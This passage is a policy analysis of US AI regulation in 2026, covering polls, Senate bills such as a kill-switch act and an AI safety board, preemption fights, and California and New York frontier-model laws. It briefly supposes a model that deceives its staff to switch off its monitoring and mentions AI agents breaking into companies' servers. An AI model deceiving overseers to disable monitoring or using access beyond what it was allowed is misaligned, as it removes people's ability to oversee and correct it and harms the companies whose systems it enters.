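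A president isn't required to get the whole industry's agreement, but a voluntary program works badly without it, and Trump's White House seems to have wanted something close to it. Trump approved the June order after he came to think that enough of the industry would accept it. Zuckerberg praised the accord as something the whole industry could agree to. If officials look for near-unanimity, one well-placed opponent can stop a plan that most companies like.

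The tariff findings apply much better to decisions about individual companies, such as the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic or the licenses for Nvidia's chips. In those cases, as with tariffs, officials can help or hurt one company without changing the rules for the rest. Fotak and colleagues' results make it more plausible that politics affected such decisions, because officials in the first Trump administration apparently favored supporters in a program with published criteria. But Fotak and colleagues found a shift of about 4 percentage points, far too small to explain a government-wide ban on one company's products.

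There are also too few AI companies for anyone to repeat the study on them. A researcher would need about 1,400 decisions in each group to reliably detect a difference as small as the one between Alder and Birch. Export license applications for AI chips might supply enough cases, since the Commerce Department decides each one separately. Federal law generally keeps those applications confidential, so Congress or an inspector general would have to obtain them first.

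## What polls and the president's own supporters say about regulation

AI was a public issue by the fall of 2026, unlike tariff exemptions, which trade officials decided on with almost nobody watching. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported from a Reuters/Ipsos poll that 69% of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown. Most Americans, including most Republicans, also wanted stricter rules. President Trump's supporters included campaigners for compulsory testing and investors who wanted almost no regulation.

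### Support for stricter rules

Fox News polled registered voters in the week before Trump cancelled the signing of the May draft. Of those polled, 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Asked which goal should have priority, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

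Another poll, by the AP-NORC Center, which is run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked whether AI was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center asked how important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). All three pollsters use random sampling, which makes their results more reliable than those of polls that people volunteer for.

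| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balara, Fox News | 15–18 May | 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public should come before innovation | 80% | 83% | 77% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 43% | 34% | 54% |
| Labow, AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |

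Democrats and Republicans nearly agreed that rules should protect the public, but they differed by 20 points or more on speed and on American leadership. Trump defends his policy mainly by citing the race with China.

Two October polls asked more directly about regulation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter rules, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the results. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for more regulation at 66%, up six points since December 2025, with only 12% wanting less. Navigator is a progressive pollster, but its figure for Republicans was also 61%.

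### How wording changes the answer

Support for slowing AI development differed widely between two September polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and gave them four options for what AI companies should do. 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down, so 77% wanted a slower pace or a halt. A week earlier, Reuters/Ipsos had asked 1,277 adults whether slowing AI development would be good or bad, and only 55% called it good.

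Opinion is very unlikely to have moved 22 points in a week. Quinnipiac offered people a reason to slow down, to understand the safety risks, and let them choose something milder than a halt. Reuters/Ipsos asked for a general verdict, and about a third of people were unsure or didn't answer. Only 13% called a slowdown bad, so its lower figure reflects uncertainty more than opposition.

Quinnipiac found more support for a specific safety rule than for a slower pace. In its poll, 86% supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The question mentions slower development only in general terms, which people may find easier to accept than the possibility that China could take the lead.

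In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents said developing AI safely and responsibly mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% said staying ahead mattered more. But those who chose safety could have assumed that the United States would stay ahead anyway. In a Politico poll the same month that explicitly mentioned the risk of falling behind, respondents were split on whether a slowdown was acceptable, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

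Change Research got a firmer answer when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. The two polls may differ partly because Change Research asked about rules, while Politico asked about slowing down, which sounds like a more certain loss. Sacks's warning about China therefore probably weakens support for regulation, especially among Trump's voters, but it doesn't clearly turn the majority against it.

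### Whom people trust to set the rules

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A University of Southern California survey found that distrust of large technology companies crossed party lines, according to *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026).

Yet in the Fox News poll in May, 54% of voters thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, slightly more than the 51% who said the same of the federal government. Voters could assign responsibility to both industry and government. People can also distrust a company and still expect it to prevent the harm its products might do.

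In December 2025, Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI. The industry got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%. Executive orders on AI therefore come from the overseer that the fewest voters chose, although most respondents probably weren't thinking about the legal difference between an order and a statute.

Navigator Research found that respondents most trusted independent experts from outside both the government and the industry. The September accord partly matches this preference because it calls for outside auditors, but the companies hire those auditors themselves.

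Voters seem to want compulsory rules as well. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that voters preferred required reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute campaigns for AI safety, and some of its questions made the alternatives unattractive, such as one in which the option of no regulation left all responsibility to users. But the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, which had no such sponsor, also found little confidence in self-regulation and majority support for a major federal role in setting safety standards.

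### The division among Trump's supporters

In mid-May, days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon, who worked in the White House in Trump's first term, and about 60 other Trump allies sent the president a letter on AI. Humans First, the conservative group that organized the letter, asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* quotes the letter's comparison of AI with nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls strictly. The letter warned that AI could help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets.

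This was much more than the White House was considering by then. Reviews under the May draft were voluntary, and Axios reported that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* describes the letter as a request for an executive order, but a president probably can't require approval of every frontier model without a new statute.

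More than half of the signatories were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Others came from AI safety groups, including Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. So the letter is better evidence of an alliance between populists and safety campaigners than of a spontaneous revolt by Trump's voters.

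The investors and executives who had backed Trump's return to office were on the other side. Kahn writes that they admired him for removing what they saw as needless bureaucracy and for embracing cryptocurrency. Most of the people who reportedly spoke to Trump against the May draft came from this group. Mark Zuckerberg, who had criticized Trump during his first term, joined the group late.

The industry can offer Trump campaign money, and investment that he can cite as proof of a strong economy, while Bannon's side can offer a large conservative audience, connections to churches, and protection from the charge that he works for billionaires. The letter attacked "unelected elites" who experiment on the public. But companies can announce investments at any time, whereas populists can punish Trump only if his supporters care enough about AI to stay home or turn against him. He also can't run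 for president again, so losing their support would hurt him mainly through Republican losses in Congress.

His supporters showed little sign of caring that much. In April, Fox News found that 57% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement had a favorable opinion of AI, compared with 43% of all voters. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, only a third of Republicans thought the administration wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, although 61% wanted stricter regulation. Many Republican voters evidently wanted more rules without blaming Trump for the lack of them.

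The day after the cancelled signing, the Future of Life Institute published a more striking result, reporting that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security. Voters can hold these views and still like AI. The institute has an interest in such numbers, so the Fox News poll is better evidence, but the two agree on the direction.

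### Why majority support has not produced binding rules

Voters cared more about other issues than about AI. In an August Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% named the cost of living as the most important factor in their midterm vote (Zapler, 2026, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*). Navigator Research also found that AI ranked behind inflation and the economy. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that AI was not most Americans' top concern and shouldn't be.

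In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. But such a question doesn't require people to give up anything else they want from a candidate, as voting does. A politician can safely ignore a widely held opinion that decides few votes.

The burden of a 90-day testing review would also fall almost entirely on a handful of developers, so each has good reason to study the draft and hire lobbyists. The benefits would be spread across the whole population. Each person would be slightly less likely to suffer from an AI-assisted attack, and nobody could tell afterward which attacks the review had prevented, so hardly anyone will spend much time or money fighting for the review.

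The harm from data centers falls on particular neighborhoods. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 72% of Americans would oppose a data center in their community, up from 65% in March, and voters rejected data centers in nearly all of November's local ballot measures. This contrast supports the argument about costs and benefits, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the May draft, which would have imposed part of the cost on them.

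Supporters of regulation also want it for different reasons. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, which testing new models for hacking ability would not address. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Majority support for "more regulation" can therefore hide disagreement about what a law should contain.

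Neither party has clearly won the public's trust on AI. Republicans had a small lead in a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, Democrats led by 42% to 29% in a Quinnipiac poll. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more, but 39% trusted neither. Some of the variation probably comes from whether pollsters offered "neither" as an answer. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center thinks either party could gain by convincing voters that it has the right approach.

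### Did public concern move the White House?

The evidence that public opinion changed Trump's mind is weak. A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in September found that 57% of Americans rated his handling of AI poorly, up seven points from March. Trump still called the AI executives' warnings a "HOAX" in September and kept promoting data centers. Zapler concluded that he follows his instincts rather than the polls.

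But Trump did sign something in both June and September, and public concern may be part of the reason. CSIS read the June order as an acknowledgment that the administration had to take some action. Its analysts mainly credited the new models' hacking abilities, though, and thought such a light order left Trump at odds with most of the country. Trump also signed the order in private, and his officials did not publish the framework that followed. This suggests that public pressure was not the main cause, since publicity would have helped to reassure voters.

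Public pressure is a more plausible cause of the accord. Trump announced it five weeks before the midterms, after a White House lunch with famous executives whose warnings he had dismissed about two weeks earlier. He also had other reasons to act, because by then AI agents had broken into several companies' systems and the executives were asking for safeguards. Public concern could explain why he wanted an announcement, but not why he chose voluntary promises, since most voters wanted requirements.

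Surveys can show which way opinion leans, but not what officials based their decisions on. The White House's own polling, or messages in which aides discussed it, would be much better evidence of that, especially from the days before each signing.

If Trump did mean the accord to reassure voters, it had little success. Reuters/Ipsos began a six-day poll in October just after he signed it, and 57% of registered voters still thought his administration wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, while 54% thought the same of Congress.

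## Bills in Congress, state laws and the routes to binding standards

Congress can make safety testing a legal duty for every frontier developer, which a president can't do by executive order. Twice in the second half of September 2026, a senator asked the Senate to pass a bill on advanced AI without a recorded vote, and each time one Republican senator blocked it. Some states have moved faster. California's rules for frontier developers have been in force since January 2026, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027, just before Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

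### How one senator can stop a bill

The Senate passes many less disputed bills by unanimous consent. A senator asks colleagues to pass a bill at once, and it passes unless somebody objects. If somebody does, the bill goes back to the ordinary route, where a committee normally considers it and the majority leader has to schedule time for it. Then 60 of the 100 senators usually have to agree to end debate before a simple majority can pass it.

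In an April floor speech reprinted by Congress.wiki (2026), a senator argued that unanimous consent was the proper way to let the city of Paducah, Kentucky, transfer three and a half acres to a Boys & Girls Club, because everyone involved wanted the transfer and it changed no national policy. A bill to regulate the country's leading AI companies fits that standard poorly, and its sponsors probably expected an objection. But their request for unanimous consent made an opponent object in public and give reasons, five weeks before an election.

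Congress has passed one AI law with the help of this procedure. The Take It Down Act, sponsored by Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by 409 to 2, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*, and Trump signed it in May 2025. Hardly anyone defended the conduct it punishes, and it imposes no requirements on how developers build or test models.

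On 30 September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill by his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

### Cruz's objection to an AI safety board

The day before, while Trump had lunch with the AI executives who signed the accord, Democrat Mark Warner had asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

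Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives his reasons from the floor:

- The bill would put too much authority in the hands of the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges".
- A federal standard must also deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, which Warner's bill did not do to his satisfaction.
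- The United States is in an economic and ideological race with China.
- Congress should not legislate on AI hastily or behind closed doors, and both parties should take part.

His complaint about haste was reasonable, since Warner's bill didn't yet have a number and few senators can have studied it. The point about judges is a substantive disagreement over design. A board that writes the rules, examines the models and decides who has broken them has great power over a few companies. Judges would check that power, but they work slowly, and a dispute over a release may need an answer within weeks.

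Cruz also told the Senate that he was working on his own bill on catastrophic risks with Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, but those talks had gone badly. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who called the bill the only one with a chance before 2027. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far it should go. On the morning Cruz objected to the finished bill, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the senators negotiating with him might not even introduce theirs before the election.

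Warner said on the floor that he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress could stand still. Two days later, he told reporters that he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). His co-sponsor Brian Schatz wanted the Senate to take up the issue between the election and January. By early December, however, Congress had passed no general law on frontier models.

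There is no public evidence that a company asked Cruz to object. He had been arguing for national rules that override state laws since at least mid-2025, and that belief alone would explain his conduct in September.

### Kill switches, testing and a ban

On 16 September, Rand Paul of Kentucky stopped the other bill, the AI Emergency Button Act from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. It would have required a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The company would have decided whether to use the switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

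Paul objected that AI would soon be used throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy rejected this because another study would mean more delay. In Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in a day on the Senate floor. Kennedy said there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to do anything.

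Better drafting could answer Paul's point about doctors. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a separate House bill that covers only the largest developers and their most powerful systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office, says the bill would also give the government emergency authority to order a shutdown after a serious incident, a power that Kennedy left out. Neither kind of switch would do much about an open-weight model that people had already copied to their own computers.

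Josh Hawley of Missouri has gone further than any other Republican senator toward binding AI standards. In September 2025, he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a risk evaluation program in the Energy Department, and developers would have to submit information to it before deploying an advanced system (Sen. Hawley's office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025)). On the day of Warner's request, Hawley called for mandatory testing before deployment in *The Washington Post*.

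Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate in February that AI was part of the most profound technological revolution in world history, according to the Congressional Record (2026). In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that is superintelligent in the usual sense, rather than the administration's, and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The list of precursors is the hardest part to get right, because a broad list would ban models people already use. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued that this one would. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

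| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duty on developers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Submit information to the Energy Department before deployment | Introduced September 2025 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Warner (D) | Give the NSA model weights 21 days before sale, or pay at least $100,000 a day | Introduced July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Keep the ability to shut down the most powerful systems | Introduced July 2026 |
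| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Build in a kill switch that the company controls | Paul objected, 16 September 2026 |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | Meet a federal board's standards and give it 45 days' access | Cruz objected, 29 September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Stop developing superintelligence and its precursors | Introduced September 2026 |

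The details of Warner's July bill come from PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Warner called his September bill "as pared down as possible", but its access period was more than twice as long as the July bill's.

### The preemption fight

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, divides Republicans more than any other AI question. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. To fit the Senate's budget rules, Republican senators made accepting the moratorium a condition for states to get money from a $500 million infrastructure program, according to TIME's *Senators Reject 10 Year Ban on State Level AI Regulation*.

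Most Democrats opposed the moratorium, so Republican leaders could lose only a few of their own senators. Hawley, Paul and Blackburn resisted it. In her article *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn counted 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors on her side. Cruz negotiated a compromise with her that would have spared child safety laws and a Tennessee law protecting musicians' voices. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Cruz said that Trump called the compromise a terrific agreement and that it could have passed easily if Blackburn had not withdrawn.

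Blackburn withdrew within 24 hours. On the floor she listed the technology bills that Congress had failed to pass and pointed out that states had passed theirs, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Cruz voted to strike his own proposal and that only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

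The count overstates the opposition, because supporters had no reason to vote for a provision that had already lost. The close contest came before the vote, when a handful of Republican senators defied the president, the committee chairman and much of the technology industry to decide the outcome. Company influence is therefore weaker in Congress than reports of phone calls to the White House might suggest, at least when companies are asking for change.

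Republican leaders tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported. They hoped to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out. Trump then signed his order of 11 December. Since a president can't cancel a state law, the order uses indirect means:

- The attorney general sets up a litigation task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
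- The Commerce Department lists the state laws that it considers onerous, and states with such laws may lose some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission explains when its own statute overrides state law.
- White House advisers draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but spare those on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI.

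The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026, but agencies missed several other deadlines. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws. Sen. Schatz introduced a bill to repeal the order. His office's *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* lists ten co-sponsors and House allies, all Democrats, so the Republicans who defeated the moratorium had not signed on to repeal the president's version of it.

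The White House sent Congress its legislative framework in March 2026. A week later, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported new momentum for a federal law but no agreement on how to pass one, with Republicans divided over AI's effects on children and voters. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also put existing federal AI programs into statute. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

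Trump's June order, signed two days earlier, had made those negotiations harder. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that Senator Mike Rounds, asked about the prospects for legislation, said he needed a few days "to put everything together again". Neither the framework nor the House draft had become law by early December. Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws and failed to replace them with national rules, as one would expect of an institution that makes any change difficult.

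### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it close to California's law.

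| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold for the main duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
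| Oversight | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, is large enough to fall under both the New York and California laws. On 1 March 2027 its staff discover that a model has deceived them to switch off its monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Larkspur has until 4 March to tell New York and until 16 March to tell California. Warner's bill would have given it until 31 March to tell the federal government, unless the incident threatened national security. For incidents without such a threat, the bill therefore allowed more time than the state laws that Cruz wants a national standard to address.

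California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Apart from deception like that of Larkspur's model, an incident generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers but hurts nobody might not count, although such break-ins alarmed Washington in the summer of 2026.

Both laws leave the content of the safety plan largely to the developer. A company must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and then follow it. It can't lie about the risks or punish employees who report dangers to the authorities. But neither state tests models before release or can block a release, and a company with an undemanding plan can easily comply. The fines are also small. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, while Warner's July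 bill would have imposed a fine of at least $3 million for keeping an unregistered model on sale for 30 days.

These are still binding standards. They require developers to publish what the September accord lets them keep private, and an attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own plan. California went further in September 2026, becoming the first state to pass a law on standards for AI audits, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Such standards could eventually give the accord's outside auditors public criteria to apply.

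### Where the companies stand

The large developers all say they prefer one national standard to fifty state ones, but they disagree about whether Congress should block state laws before it has a replacement.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In 2025, Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt, but wrote that a federal transparency standard could later supersede state laws. OpenAI and Google both asked the White House in March 2025 for protection from state rules, when no federal standard existed. According to Euronews (2025), Meta told the administration that "onerous" reporting and testing, or rules based on "obsolete measurements", would hold back American innovation. "Obsolete measurements" could describe the computing threshold that California and New York both chose.

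| Company | Preemption | Federal standard | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only with a strong federal standard | An agency that can block releases | Endorsed SB 53 |
| OpenAI | Asked for it in 2025 | Testing built on CAISI | Welcomed the amended RAISE Act but preferred a federal law |
| Google | Asked for it in 2025 | An industry body under government supervision | Opposed a stricter California bill in 2024 |
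| Meta | Asked for changes to state legislation in 2025 | Opposed onerous testing and reporting | Funds campaign groups in state elections |

OpenAI's position has probably moved the most. In 2025 it proposed cooperating voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state laws, but it later accepted a state law with fines. One explanation is that the amended New York law added little to what California already required. A company's support for a state law is better evidence of its views when the law requires something new of it.

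### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, but he will still be able to object to unanimous consent requests. His objections will matter less because a majority leader who wants a bill can give it floor time. Opponents could still filibuster the bill, and Trump could veto it.

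*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but says a federal standard could follow. The Cato Institute post *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that the threat of a veto leaves room only for light rules. Both could be right, since a light federal standard might leave most state laws in place.

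| Route | Companies it would bind | Who can block it | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute the president would sign | All frontier developers | Trump; 41 senators | Trump drops his opposition, or two-thirds of each house override him |
| Preemption in return for a federal standard | All frontier developers | Trump; 41 senators; Democrats or Republicans who defend state laws | The parties agree which state laws to displace |
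| Conditions on procurement | Companies that sell to the government | Trump; courts, if he stretches the statute | Officials write a standard that contracts can cite |
| State law | Large developers that operate in the state | Congress; federal courts; governors | Already in force in California |
| Lawsuits | The defendant | Judges and juries; Congress, by granting immunity | Somebody suffers harm and can prove the cause |

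### A statute the president would sign

Trump opposed federal AI legislation when he signed the accord. If he vetoes a bill, Congress needs two-thirds of those voting in each house to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress overrode him only once in his first term, in January 2021, after he vetoed the annual defense bill. This suggests that a testing requirement would be much harder to veto in a defense bill than on its own, although negotiators from both parties would first have to agree to include it.

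Trump would probably find it easiest to sign a bill that turns the accord into law. The six companies have already accepted in writing that this might make sense over time. The most important addition would be a requirement that auditors report to a federal agency rather than only to the company's leaders, which Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has suggested, according to The News International. Such a bill would be far weaker than Warner's. Democrats who campaigned on AI might prefer to pass a strong bill, let Trump veto it and use the veto as an issue in the 2028 election.

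A disaster could change the politics quickly. In June 2002 the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud. About five weeks later President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the Senate had passed by 99 to 0 and the House by 423 to 3. Congress could move that fast partly because committees had been working on the bill since the collapse of Enron the year before. Even if Warner's and Lieu's bills make no progress in 2027, they could help Congress act quickly after a disaster, since frightened legislators tend to use a text that already exists.

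### Trading preemption for a federal standard

Trading preemption of state laws for a federal standard would give each party something it can't get alone. Republicans have failed twice to pass preemption by itself, and Democrats can't easily pass a federal standard without Republican votes and Trump's signature. Cruz has insisted that any federal standard also address state laws, and the House draft from June is an early version of this trade.

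It will be difficult to agree on which state laws federal rules should displace. Thousands of pages of state law mention AI, on subjects from hiring to chatbots for children, and only a small part concerns frontier models. A narrow deal would displace only SB 53, the RAISE Act and similar laws, which Democrats could accept if the federal rules were at least as strict. A broad deal would also displace laws on deepfakes, discrimination or child safety, and the senators who blocked the 2025 moratorium would have the same reasons to object.

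If preemption starts when the bill is signed but the federal standard has to wait for an agency to write rules, developers could go years without being bound by either the state laws or the federal standard, especially under an administration that doesn't want the rules. Supporters of regulation should therefore insist that state laws stay in force until the federal standard takes effect. The three-year limit in the House draft offers a different protection, because states could act again if Congress failed to, but it would also give the industry a strong reason to ask for an extension.

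This route to a national standard looks the most likely to succeed under Trump, because only it offers him and the companies something they have repeatedly asked for. It is still more likely to fail than to pass in 2027. Talks between Klobuchar (a Democrat), Cruz (the most determined supporter of preemption) and Thune (the Senate majority leader) failed to produce a bill, even in a month of alarming news about AI.

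### Conditions on procurement

A 1949 procurement law lets a president set conditions for federal contractors without a new statute if they serve economy and efficiency in government purchasing. Several appeals courts ruled against President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors because they thought it went beyond what that law allows. A safety rule for AI models that the government itself uses would be easier to defend in court, since a buyer has an obvious interest in whether a product works safely.

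Trump could immediately require safety conditions in federal AI contracts, so the obstacle is political. His administration has so far used its buying power instead to make suppliers drop their own restrictions on military uses of AI. Congress could impose safety conditions through a spending or defense bill, but Trump could veto it. Officials would also need a published standard to put in the contracts. The internal standards that the six companies owe in January might serve as a first draft if the companies published them.

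Conditions in federal contracts would apply to most leading American developers, because they all want government business, but a developer could leave the federal market if meeting them became too expensive.

### State law

States can pass AI laws without Trump's consent, and these laws are the only binding standards for frontier developers now in force in the United States. A developer that follows California's rules for its main model will usually follow them across the country, because writing a separate safety plan for each state would make little sense.

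Congress could override these laws, but the new Democratic majorities are unlikely to do so without something in return. The courts are a more immediate threat. The December order tells the litigation task force to argue, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pigs. Companies might do better by arguing that forcing them to publish safety plans violates the First Amendment, because courts have sometimes struck down laws that compel businesses to speak.

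Enforcement is another weakness. A state attorney general has to notice that a company has departed from its published plan and prove it with evidence that the company mostly controls. The first case against a large developer will show how effective the duty to follow a plan is. Legislators could then raise the fines or add compulsory audits, though governors have been cautious. California's Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill in 2024 before signing SB 53, and Hochul obtained her amendments before signing the RAISE Act.

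### The courts

States and private plaintiffs can also sue developers under general law. Florida sued OpenAI in September 2026, and OpenAI already faced a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. David Sacks has argued that existing laws will punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply in The News International that those laws apply only after the damage has occurred, which is a serious problem if the damage could be very large.

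A judgment binds only the company that loses, but it can influence others. If a jury finds that a careful developer would have tested a model for a certain danger, other developers' lawyers and insurers will want to see that test. A settlement can be more exact, because a state can make a company agree to specific safeguards and ask a judge to enforce them. Both take time, and a contested case can easily last three years, during which the developer may replace the model several times.

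Congress could strengthen the liability route without creating a regulator. Hawley plans a bill on AI companies' liability, according to Roll Call, and it might attract senators who distrust both federal agencies and large technology companies. Cruz wants independent judges instead of a powerful board, which also suggests a role for the courts, although he might not like the results. A liability law would still need Trump's signature, and developers that are willing to accept audits may fight much harder against paying damages.
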